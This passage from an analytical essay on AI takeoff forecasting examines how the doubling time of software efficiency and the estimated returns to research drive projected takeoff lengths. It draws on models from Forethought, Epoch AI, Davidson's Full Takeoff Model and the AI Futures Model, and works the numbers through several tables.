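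Removing D from the inputs doesn't make the forecast more certain either. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the 19-year stage runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the 95-year stage extends to a million years. If matching the best researcher took another 10 years instead of 5, the calculation that gives 19 years would give 60. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an outside critique, describes the reasoning behind the 95 years as too confusing to interpret. AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a new model in December 2025.

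### Years of progress compressed into one year

In their Forethought report, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year after full automation, rather than when superintelligence arrives.

If r is 1, the doubling time D doesn't affect how many years of software progress companies get in one year. Efficiency has recently doubled 12/D times a year, with D in months. After full automation, an initial speed-up of f raises this to 12f/D, which is f times the recent rate for any D. With an f of 8, companies get eight years of software progress in one year, whether efficiency had been doubling every 2 months or every 13. Forethought would report this as four years of overall AI progress, because it attributes half of past progress to software and half to compute.

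If r is above 1, D only partly cancels out. At Forethought's middle values, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 96.6% as long as the one before. The table shows the first year with an initial eightfold speed-up, ignoring any limit on software improvement.

| Doubling time D | Doublings in the first year, r = 1 | Years of software progress, r = 1 | Doublings in the first year, r = 1.2 | Years of software progress, r = 1.2 |
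|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 7.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 months | 12.0 | 8 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| 4.5 months | 21.3 | 8 | 37.4 | 14.0 |

When r is 1.2, cutting the doubling time D from 13 months to 4.5 multiplies the number of doublings by 4.5 but increases the years of progress by only about 55%. A reader who saw only the years could easily conclude that the doubling time hardly matters.

The cancellation no longer holds at shorter doubling times. With Forethought's own D of 3 months, the equation without a ceiling reaches infinity after 11 months, so the number of years of progress in the first year is not finite. Forethought avoids this by making r fall as software approaches its limits. The result then depends heavily on the distance to those limits, which Forethought also states in years. It converts 6 to 16 factors of ten into 6 to 16 years of progress, on the grounds that effective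 compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

That conversion depends on D. If efficiency doubled every 2 months while training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow almost 300-fold a year. The middle estimate of 11 factors of ten would then equal about four and a half years of progress instead of 11. Shortening only the doubling time in the simulation, while leaving the limits at 11 years, therefore also moves the limits much further away in terms of efficiency. The limits are already uncertain, and in an online exchange with a critic, Davidson, of Forethought, agreed that his range for them should be much wider.

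The best unit for the distance to superintelligence depends on the evidence used to estimate it. Greenblatt's guess is a multiple of effective compute, which converts into doublings, so the assumed D has its full effect on the projection. But people can also estimate the distance from past progress. Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Someone who thinks superintelligence is about as far beyond the first automated researchers as o3 was beyond GPT-2 can call that six years of progress without knowing D.

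Even then, D affects the length of a takeoff with fixed compute, because part of those six years of progress came from extra chips. Suppose that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout. If D was 2 months, most of the progress came from software, and software alone could produce the same total progress in about 8 years at the human pace. If D was 13 months, it would need about 20 years. The 6.5-fold range in D therefore becomes a 2.5-fold range in the time software would need at the human pace. If AI speeds up software progress by a fixed factor, takeoff length also varies 2.5-fold.

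## What happens if only the returns to research change?

With the doubling time D held at 4.5 months, a 20-doubling takeoff lasts anywhere from nine months to about a century across plausible values of r, the returns to research. Varying D across its whole working range changed the takeoff's length only 6.5-fold. But nearly all of the spread from r comes from values below 1, where progress slows down after full automation. Among values above 1, r matters about as much as D.

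### Why the effect is so lopsided

The formula for takeoff length depends on the returns to research only through lambda − beta, so the table keeps lambda at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 and changes beta.

| Lambda − beta | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.82 | 123% | 102 years |
| −0.1 | 0.93 | 107% | 16 years |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 7.5 years |
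| 0.1 | 1.08 | 93% | 4.2 years |
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 76% | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 50% | 9 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. That increase compounds 19 times, so the twentieth doubling takes 52 times as long as the first, or about 19 and a half years. The first ten doublings take 11 years in total, and the last ten take 91.

Above the threshold, higher returns can save much less time. The first doubling takes 4.5 months however large r is, so the total can't fall below that. Raising lambda − beta from 0 to 0.39 cuts the other 19 doublings from about seven years to 14 months, and raising it again to 1.0 saves only another ten months. The same increase of 0.2 shortens takeoff by more than 11 years if lambda − beta starts at −0.1, but by only about a month and a half if it starts at 0.8.

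If the pace changes continuously instead of only between doublings, the range gets slightly wider, from 6.5 months to 114 years.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out superintelligence. The 102 years mostly means that software improvements alone would not reach it quickly. It isn't a forecast, because an eightfold initial speed-up, Forethought's middle assumption, would cut it to about 13 years, and AI companies would presumably buy more chips at some point in a century.

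### Estimates of r for AI research

The estimates behind the 1.39 come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compare how fast software efficiency and research effort grew in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

Nobody has a good count of research effort, so the estimates use the number of published papers in OpenAlex, a public database. For language models, the count covers papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. One advantage of counting papers rather than people is that more productive researchers get more weight.

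The data on efficiency are even more limited. Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate for each subfield, with no year-by-year series, so they can't fit a curve. Instead, they start with a deliberately wide range of possible values for lambda and beta and use the growth rate to narrow it.

This gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two subfields.

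With lambda again at 1.40 and D at 4.5 months, the formula gives a takeoff lasting between 9 months and 4.4 years across the language-model interval for r, about a sixfold range. Across the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, takeoff lasts between 11 months and about 1,250 years. The language-model interval is wider, but it stays above the threshold of 1. The most important thing about the uncertainty in r is therefore whether it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

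Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of research effort for language models, which puts r slightly below 1, although the language-model interval alone might suggest that r is probably safely above 1. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so total research input grew by about 1.15 log points a year. They put efficiency growth at 1.1, which gives an r of about 0.96.

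In October 2026, Tadepalli estimated the returns from efficiency gains on tasks that AI can already do at 1.07, which is also close to the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

### What better data showed for chess

The best data on returns to software research come from computer chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that was updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They converted about 255 measurements of its playing strength into equivalent savings of compute, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on the project's testing platform.

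The paper's best fit has a lambda of 0.39, a beta of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error on r is 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are possible here too.

Chess is a different kind of software, and a count of tests measures experiments at least as much as it measures researchers. Contributors may also run more tests when an approach looks promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this.

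The more worrying result for AI came from applying a cruder method to the same data. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This shortcut works if effort and efficiency have both been growing at steady exponential rates for a long time, but otherwise it can fail badly, especially when lambda is small.

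For computer vision, the shortcut gives 1.45 and the 2024 study's fuller method gives 1.44. This agreement offers little reassurance, because with only one growth rate as input, the fuller method was unlikely to reveal a problem. If the AI estimates were too high by the same factor as the crude chess estimate, every central value would fall below 1. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error, but the available data couldn't reveal it.

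### Why r alone does not fix the pace

Two models with the same r can project very different takeoffs. Rewriting the difference between lambda and beta in terms of r shows why:

lambda − beta = lambda × (1 − 1/r)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r. How much it does so with each doubling also depends on lambda. With r at about 1.39, takeoff takes longer as lambda falls:

| Lambda | Beta | Lambda − beta | 20 doublings |
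|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 25 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 42 months |

Below the threshold, a low lambda has the opposite effect and makes the slowdown gentler. The chess estimate has almost the same r (about 0.82) as the first row of the earlier table, but its lambda and beta give a takeoff of about 14 years instead of 102.

A low lambda therefore narrows the range from both ends. When lambda was 1.40, the interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09 gave a takeoff between 11 months and 1,250 years. With lambda at 0.5, the same interval gives 26 months to 34 years, which reduces the range from more than 1,000-fold to 15-fold. Much of r's apparent effect on these projections comes from the high lambda.

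A lambda of 1.40 is hard to believe. Economists usually assume that lambda is at most 1. Tadepalli builds this limit into his model, and Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. A lambda above 1 would mean that researchers make each other more productive as their numbers grow. That could happen in a small field where people share tools and ideas, but it is a strange assumption for a workforce already in the millions. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, a lambda of 1.40 would by itself speed up research almost 16,000-fold, compared with about 32-fold for a lambda of 0.5.

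Ho and Whitfill don't defend values above 1. In a footnote, they call earlier estimates of this kind unrealistic and partly blame a shortage of data, which makes lambda and beta hard to estimate individually. They hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. The criticism seems to apply equally to their own estimates, since their three central values average 1.40.

Lambda and beta are hard to estimate separately because effort and efficiency have tended to grow together. If both grow exponentially, only the ratio of lambda to beta affects the fit, so a lambda of 1.40 with a beta of 1.01 fits the record exactly as well as a lambda of 0.70 with a beta of about 0.5. Erdil and colleagues illustrate the problem with data on American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, which makes the 67 years of data about as informative as three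 independent observations for separating lambda from beta.

The problem is worse for AI, where the 2024 study's 90% interval for lambda in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. The study began with a median guess of 1 and a range of 0.08 to 12.7, so the data narrowed the range but still left lambda highly uncertain. If r is 1.39 and lambda stays within its usual limit, the 20 doublings should take at least 25 months, not 19.

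Even with a lower lambda, the equation sets no hard limit on parallel work, so an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in an instant. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't do this in five minutes, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative equation from the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits the progress that extra researchers can add. This equation is more realistic but harder to estimate.

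### Reasons r could be too low

The paper count may miss slower-growing sources of research effort. Residual connections, which help train very deep neural networks, came to language models from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work behind them. The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research that the company used. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than AI companies' staff and compute. Including them would lower the estimated growth of research input, so the same efficiency gains would imply a higher r.

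That correction could be small. Academic ideas may contribute little at the frontier if they don't work at the scale of the largest models. Chan and colleagues also note that leaving out a neighbouring field matters only if its workforce grew at a different rate. Omitting a field that grew at the same rate would understate the size of the research effort but not its growth rate, and r depends on the growth rate.

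Most estimates also leave out gains made after pre-training. Including those gains would raise r if the input data already counts the people who produced them. If it doesn't, a fair estimate would also have to add their work to the inputs, and r could rise or fall.

The usual model may also understate the value of ability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one, as Tadepalli argues, better AI models would add more to research than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill accept that this could raise r a lot. But they argue that a model of rising intelligence should also measure progress in terms of intelligence, which has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute. That would lower r, and there is very little evidence on which effect is larger.

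### Reasons r could be too high

Growing compute may have inflated r as well as the efficiency rates. Davidson suggests that each new scale of hardware made some easy discoveries available, which wouldn't happen in a takeoff with fixed compute. He therefore lowers his estimate of r, citing a way of measuring efficiency in image recognition that tries to avoid this problem and gives a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9.

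Researchers can often predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and they may get better at it. Better predictions would help them find large-scale improvements without more hardware, but wouldn't help with discoveries that only matter at scales no company can afford.

A more damaging possibility is that experiments are a major input to research. Full automation provides a huge supply of labour but no extra chips. Forethought allows for this by multiplying lambda by labour's share of research input, which it assumes is half. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in the OpenAI calculation, labour's share is only a third. Ho and Whitfill note that this would divide all their estimates of r by three, putting them all below 1. The central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6.

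In Chan and colleagues' projection, this correction divides lambda by three and leaves beta unchanged, so lambda − beta falls from 0.39 to −0.54. The 20 doublings then take about 1,500 years instead of 19 months.

Better software reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments if researchers can learn what they need from small models of constant size. But if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the larger experiments use up the efficiency gains. If a company becomes ten times more efficient, for example, each experiment also needs ten times as much effective compute, so the company can't run any more experiments than before on the same chips.

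Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the version that ignores the need for frontier-scale experiments, labour and compute appear to be substitutes, so a company short of chips can make up for it with more researchers. In the version that includes that need, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers soon have little to do without more compute.

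The second version is worse for a software intelligence explosion than dividing r by three. If each input is essential, progress with fixed compute eventually depends on the number of experiments the company can run, and even a very high ratio of lambda to beta wouldn't keep progress accelerating. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because small experiments sometimes predict large training runs well and sometimes miss what works at the frontier. Data from four companies over eleven years isn't enough to determine which is more common. But none of the upward corrections has an estimated size comparable to a factor of three, so an r of 1.39 looks more likely to be too high than too low for a takeoff with fixed compute.

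## Why does a new efficiency rate also change the estimated returns?

Changing the doubling time D while holding r fixed is often wrong, because many estimates of r depend on dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. A faster efficiency rate therefore shortens the first doubling after full automation and also raises r, which makes each later doubling shorter relative to the one before. If r changes with D in this way, increasing D from 2 months to 13 lengthens takeoff more than 1,000-fold, compared with 6.5-fold if r is held fixed.

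### Deriving r from two growth rates

The derivation starts from the equation for the growth rate of software:

growth rate = c × A^(−beta) × E^lambda

Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_E the growth rate of research input, both in log points per year. Taking logarithms and working out how fast each side changes gives

yearly change in ln(g_A) = lambda × g_E − beta × g_A

More research input pushes the growth rate up by lambda × g_E a year, and harder problems pull it down by beta × g_A. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel, so

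r = lambda / beta = g_A / g_E

Erdil and colleagues apply this to the American economy, where productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input grew 5.15%. The ratio is about 0.27, close to the 0.25 they get from a full statistical fit.

If research input doubles every H months and efficiency doubles every D months, then the returns are r = H / D. Returns are above 1 whenever efficiency doubles faster than research input.

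Tadepalli obtains the same ratio for inference efficiency. In his model, each 1% rise in the general level of AI technology makes AI eta percent cheaper to run. The technology level has no natural unit, so nobody can measure eta or beta separately. But during steady growth, lambda × eta / beta equals the growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also derive the ratio in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think growth has been steady enough for the ratio to be a reasonable guide, but don't expect that to last if AI starts to speed up its own development.

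### How Eth and Davidson reached a range of 1 to 4

The best-known estimate of r for AI software comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). For several fields, the paper compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

Eth and Davidson's simplest calculation covers algorithms of all kinds, most of them unrelated to AI. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. They measure research effort by the number of American programming jobs, which grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of computer science degrees, which grew 20-fold to 25-fold. Those increases are equivalent to roughly 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an r of 4. Using log points instead gives about 3.6. They tell readers to be especially cautious about this estimate,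 which seems right, since most programmers and computer science graduates do not invent algorithms.

Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition, where they rely on an Epoch AI analysis. It uses the number of researchers as the input and estimates r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Efficiency in that field doubled about every 9 months, so an r of 1.4 corresponds to research input doubling about every 12.6 months. But Eth and Davidson also cite an older OpenAI study in which the compute needed to train an image recognition system halved only every 16 months. With the same growth in research input, that rate would give an r of about 0.8. The two studies cover different years, but a reader who preferred the slower rate would conclude that progress fizzles out.

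Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upward. Improvements made after pre-training and methods that let a model produce text faster both multiply the gains from better training, and they think including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. This is a judgement based on several pieces of evidence rather than the result of multiplying these factors, since doubling 1.4 twice would give 5.6.

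Finally, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a takeoff with fixed hardware, because growing compute may have inflated past returns.

Separately, Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 6 months, midway between 8 months for training and about 4 months for the cost of running a model. They never divide this rate by the growth of research input, so a new measurement for language models would change their D without changing their r. Their illustrations also treat D and r as independent, starting every scenario with software doubling in one month and varying only r.

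### How fast is research input growing?

Calculating r for language models requires a figure for research input, and staff is the easiest input to count. Ho and Whitfill put staff growth at OpenAI at 0.85 log points a year. Epoch AI data on several AI companies show headcount growing by about 140% a year, or 0.88 log points, since the release of ChatGPT. Tadepalli averages the two to get 0.86. Whitfill and Wu find a similar pace from 2022 to 2024, with headcount at both OpenAI and Anthropic growing twofold to threefold a year.

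These counts cover all employees, not only researchers. If companies hired salespeople faster than scientists, research input grew by less than 0.86 and the true r is higher.

The choice of whose research to count matters more. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, a narrow measure of input can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If outside research matters much at the frontier, 0.86 is too high.

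Counting experiment compute as a research input moves the figure in the opposite direction. With compute included, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI was 1.15. Cunningham and colleagues likewise weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They assume that staff and experiment compute both triple each year, so total research input grows by 1.10 log points a year. They assume efficiency also triples each year, which makes r exactly 1. The same paper lists a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once all stages of development are included. Using that rate would give an r of 2.1.

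Staff counts may soon become a poor measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their figure because they don't know how much companies spend on it. As AI systems do more of the research, dividing by staff growth alone will attribute progress from AI labour to human researchers, and the estimate of r will be too high.

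### Moving both inputs together

With research input growing at 0.86 log points a year, its doubling time, H, is about 9.7 months, so r is 9.7 / D, where D is the doubling time of efficiency in months. If lambda is 1, its usual upper limit, beta is 1/r, or D / 9.7. A longer D therefore implies a higher beta, which means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. The table compares takeoffs that use these values of r with takeoffs that hold r at 1.2.

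| Doubling time D | Recalculated r | 20 doublings, r recalculated | 20 doublings, r held at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.8 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| 4.5 months | 2.1 | 14.5 months | 36 months |
| 8 months | 1.2 | 64 months | 64 months |
| 13 months | 0.74 | 470 years | 8.7 years |

When r moves with D, the longest takeoff is about 1,200 times the shortest.

Most of that increase happens at the slow end of the range. When D rises from 2 to 4.5 months, a factor of 2.25, takeoff length rises by a factor of about 3, so recalculating r makes only a modest difference. When D rises from 8 to 13 months, a factor of 1.6, takeoff length rises by a factor of almost 90. At 13 months, each doubling takes 27% longer than the last.

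Neither the 470 years nor the 102 years in the earlier table is a forecast. An eightfold initial speed-up would cut the 470 years to just under 60.

A lower lambda narrows this range too. If lambda is 0.5, the same four values of r give takeoffs from about 8 months to 84 years, a range of about 120-fold, which is still far wider than 6.5-fold.

### The doubling time at which r crosses 1

Returns equal 1 when efficiency and research input grow at the same rate, so the threshold doubling time is H, or about 9.7 months. Progress after full automation accelerates if D is shorter than H and slows if D is longer. At the threshold, the 20 doublings take about 16 years.

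This threshold of 9.7 months is well inside the measured range. The text-prediction study's central estimate of 8.4 months gives an r of 1.15 and a takeoff of just under 7 years. The retraining study's 11 months gives an r of 0.88 and a takeoff of about 52 years. A difference of less than three months in D, which would matter little if r were fixed, changes the result from acceleration to slowdown. The main intervals from the benchmark, time-horizon, price and text-prediction studies all include 9.7 months, so none of them is enough on its own to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on.

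The threshold also depends on the measure of research input, as the next table shows for D = 8 months and lambda = 1.

| Research input | Log points per year | Threshold D | r if D is 8 months | 20 doublings if D is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 40 months | 5.0 | 19 months |
| Low end of Tadepalli's range | 0.64 | 13.0 months | 1.6 | 34 months |
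| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 9.7 months | 1.2 | 64 months |
| Staff and compute, both tripling | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 0.95 | 20 years |
| OpenAI staff and compute | 1.15 | 7.2 months | 0.90 | 29 years |

At 0.64 log points a year, the threshold is 13 months, so r is at least 1 across almost all of the working range for D. At 1.15, the threshold drops to 7.2 months, which puts the 8-month doubling time on the slowing side instead of the accelerating side. The 0.64 figure is less well supported than the others because no dataset gives it directly. Tadepalli chose it to be proportionally as far below 0.86 as 1.15 is above it.

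Uncertainty about research input matters less when efficiency is improving quickly. With a doubling time (D) of 4.5 months, raising the research input figure from 0.64 to 1.15 lengthens takeoff only from 12 months to 19. A very accurate count of researchers is therefore necessary for someone who thinks D is about 8 months, but not for someone confident that it is under 5.

### When one measurement should change both inputs

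Recalculating r makes sense when researchers revise their estimate of how fast efficiency grew over some period but not their estimate of research input over that period. If the same input produced more progress than they had thought, the returns to research must have been higher. This partly applies to the disagreement between MIRI's doubling time of 2 to 3 months and the slower estimates, because that disagreement is about how much progress the industry has made in recent years.

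The link can also show that a value of D is implausible. A doubling time of 2 months implies an r of 4.8, while the central estimates that Tadepalli collects for AI and related software all lie between 0.8 and 4. Anyone who accepts the 2-month figure has to accept unusually high returns or find a research input that the staff count missed. Returns that high are possible. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they suspect both are somewhat too high. But a missed input seems the more natural explanation, since staff counts leave out compute, which is growing fast.

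A fall in D over time does not by itself justify a higher r. Suppose AI companies began hiring twice as fast and efficiency eventually grew twice as fast. D would halve, but r would stay the same because both growth rates had doubled. Takeoff would then shorten only in proportion to D.

#### Rates from different years

The ratio can mislead if its two growth rates come from different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but his efficiency rate gives half its weight to prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and half to studies that begin in 2012. He acknowledges the mismatch. If research input grew more slowly before 2022, dividing the older efficiency rates by recent staff growth underestimates r.

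Matching the years doesn't fully solve the problem, because efficiency growth takes time to respond to faster hiring. Rearranging the equation for the change in growth gives a correction:

r = g_A / g_E + (yearly change in ln(g_A)) / (beta × g_E)

If efficiency growth is speeding up, the simple ratio is too low. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency doubled over two years, an increase of 0.35 log points a year. With a beta of 0.5 and research input growing at 0.86, correcting for the speedup would add about 0.8 to r. The real correction could be much smaller, since better algorithms explain only part of the recent acceleration in AI capability.

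If growth is slowing, the ratio is too high. That would explain most of the error in the chess data, where the ratio gave 2.4 and the careful estimate was 0.83. The lambda and beta from the careful estimate imply that Stockfish's rate of improvement should have been falling by about 12% a year.

#### Gains that depended on more compute

A modeller must also treat compute the same way in both growth rates. One consistent choice is to take the efficiency rate from a period when compute was growing and count compute as part of research input, as Ho and Whitfill do for OpenAI. The resulting r describes researchers and compute growing together, so modelling a takeoff with fixed compute still requires reducing r to labour's share.

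The other choice is to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved without extra compute, then divide that rate by staff growth alone. Forethought's 13-month doubling time is an estimate of this kind. Dividing the growth rate it implies by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 0.74.

Pairing the 13-month doubling time with research input of 1.15 counts the same problem twice, because it removes the benefits of compute growth from the output but still counts compute as an input. This pairing gives an r of 0.56 and a takeoff of about 93,000 years.

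Eth and Davidson roughly halve r to account for fixed hardware, which can lead to the same mistake. Lengthening D from 7 months to 13 lowers a calculated r by almost the same proportion, from 1.4 to 0.74. A modeller who starts with 0.74 and then halves it for fixed hardware would get 0.37, but most of that second reduction would be unjustified.

#### Returns borrowed from another field

Some models take D and r from different fields, so a new measurement of language models does not automatically change r. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets the returns to software research at 1.25, based on work in fields such as computer vision and chess. It separately sets the starting growth rate of software at 70% a year, a doubling time of about 12 months. Forethought's middle value of 1.2 for r also draws on computer vision, while its doubling time comes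 from language models.

In these models, changing D alone is the right way to test the effect of the starting speed, because a faster rate for language models isn't direct evidence about the returns to research in computer vision. But the new D and the old r may not fit what actually happened. With staff growing at 0.86 log points a year, *GATE*'s 70% growth rate would give an r of about 0.8, not 1.25. An r of 1.25 would require research input to have grown by only 0.56 log points a year.

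The borrowed value could still be the better estimate, because image recognition has a longer record and a bad count of AI company researchers would make the calculated r wrong. However, a modeller who keeps r at 1.25 while varying the doubling time from 13 months to 2 is also assuming that research input grew by between 0.5 and 3.3 log points a year. A 2-month doubling time would require research input to grow about 28-fold a year, far faster than staff or chip counts have grown.

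## What do sensitivity tests of full takeoff simulations show?

In simulations where compute keeps growing and AI takes over research gradually, the doubling time D and the returns r tend to matter less than in the basic equation. When Davidson ranked the inputs of his Full Takeoff Model, the best-known example, by their effect on takeoff speed, the returns to software research came fourth, behind two guesses about how much compute is required and one about how well researchers work in parallel. D is not on the list because Davidson used it only to work out the returns.

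### The Full Takeoff Model

The model comes from Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which measures takeoff from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. Later simulations kept parts of its design.

In the model, what AI can do depends on the effective compute used in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Davidson's central guess is that automating every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is possible.

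AI speeds up research well before it can do every research task. If AI has taken over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running huge numbers of AI workers on the automated tasks raises this multiplier further, up to a limit of 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's preferred assumption about bottlenecks. Automating half the tasks therefore speeds up research between twofold and eightfold. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the study, Davidson compares simulations with and without AI automation. In his central scenario, automation shortens takeoff from 14 years to 5.

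Once investors take AI seriously and the first surge in spending is over, effective compute grows by about 0.9 log points a year before any help from AI, and software accounts for 0.31 of that. Doubling the rate of software progress would therefore speed up this growth by only about a third, whereas it would double the speed of a takeoff with fixed compute.

#### The efficiency rate enters through the returns

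Davidson projects software growth by multiplying the growth rate of research spending by r, rather than by choosing a doubling time. He uses measured efficiency only to estimate r. He starts from OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for efficiency in image recognition, or 0.52 log points a year. Spending on computer vision research grew about 20% a year, and dividing the efficiency growth rate by the spending growth rate gives an r of roughly 2.5.

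He then halves this from 2.5 to 1.25, because image recognition researchers can quickly see whether an idea works, and he expects slower progress towards something nobody has built before. The adjustment follows an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which put the doubling time at two to three years. Keeping 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

The input data are as uncertain as the adjustment. Davidson's figures for growth in AI software research range from 20% to 42% a year, and the higher figure would have given an r of about 1.2 before any halving.

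His low, central and high values for r are 0.8, 1.25 and 5. If research input grows 20% a year, efficiency doubles about every 4.3 years, 2.8 years and 8 months, respectively. The fastest efficiency growth he tested is therefore close to the older text-prediction estimate for language models, and slower than most of the newer ones. His range for r has held up much better than these growth rates, because research input has also grown faster than he assumed.

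#### What the ranking covers

To rank the inputs, Davidson moved each one from a conservative value to an aggressive one and left the others alone. These mattered most for takeoff speed, in order:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which is lambda.
4. The returns to software research.
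5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How severely the tasks AI can't yet do hold up research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

Lambda's third place may partly reflect the effect of r, the returns to research. Historical data determine only the ratio of lambda to beta, so a modeller who lowers lambda should lower beta by the same factor. If the test changed lambda without adjusting beta, it also changed r.

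The ranking also does not cover the period after full automation. Davidson gives that period less attention, but he guesses that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. He supports this with a rough calculation that depends directly on D. If about 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes this rises 100-fold by the time of full automation, to 4 million. A hundred million AI researchers would do that much work in about two weeks, although Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months today instead of every two years, the same calculation would give less than three days.

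#### What has replaced its inputs

A doubling time of two to three years is now far outside the measured range for language models. Davidson's median training requirement, 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, is also dated. He adapted it from Cotra's estimates of the computation done by the human brain. AI Futures Project instead extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute automated coding will need. It reports that updating the figures for compute and algorithms moves the Full Takeoff Model's median date for full automation from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

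### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, AI 2027's successor, has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third ends with superintelligence.

In this model, research effort depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and research taste. More effort makes software more efficient, but each further gain takes more effort than the last. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste. Once a company has plenty of automated coders, it runs short of compute for experiments, so better coding adds less and less. Better taste still helps because the company gets more out of each experiment.

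Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore focus on whether taste alone could keep progress accelerating. They estimate this from three inputs: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With the median values, each doubling of the AI speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Progress accelerates in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% it accelerates at least as strongly as in AI 2027.

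The December 2025 announcement explains these results by comparing the two models and doesn't rank the inputs one at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the change to how quickly taste improves. They had already estimated the gap between top and median researchers for the old forecast, and their new assumption about ideas getting harder is still fairly optimistic. They based the speed of improvement in taste on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures, which is reasonable, but research taste could easily improve faster or slower than the measured skills.

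#### Translating taste into returns

The basic equation can express the same idea. Let U be the AI speed-up, and suppose it doubles k times for each doubling of software efficiency. With coding and compute held fixed,

growth rate = c × U × A^(−beta), where U = A^k

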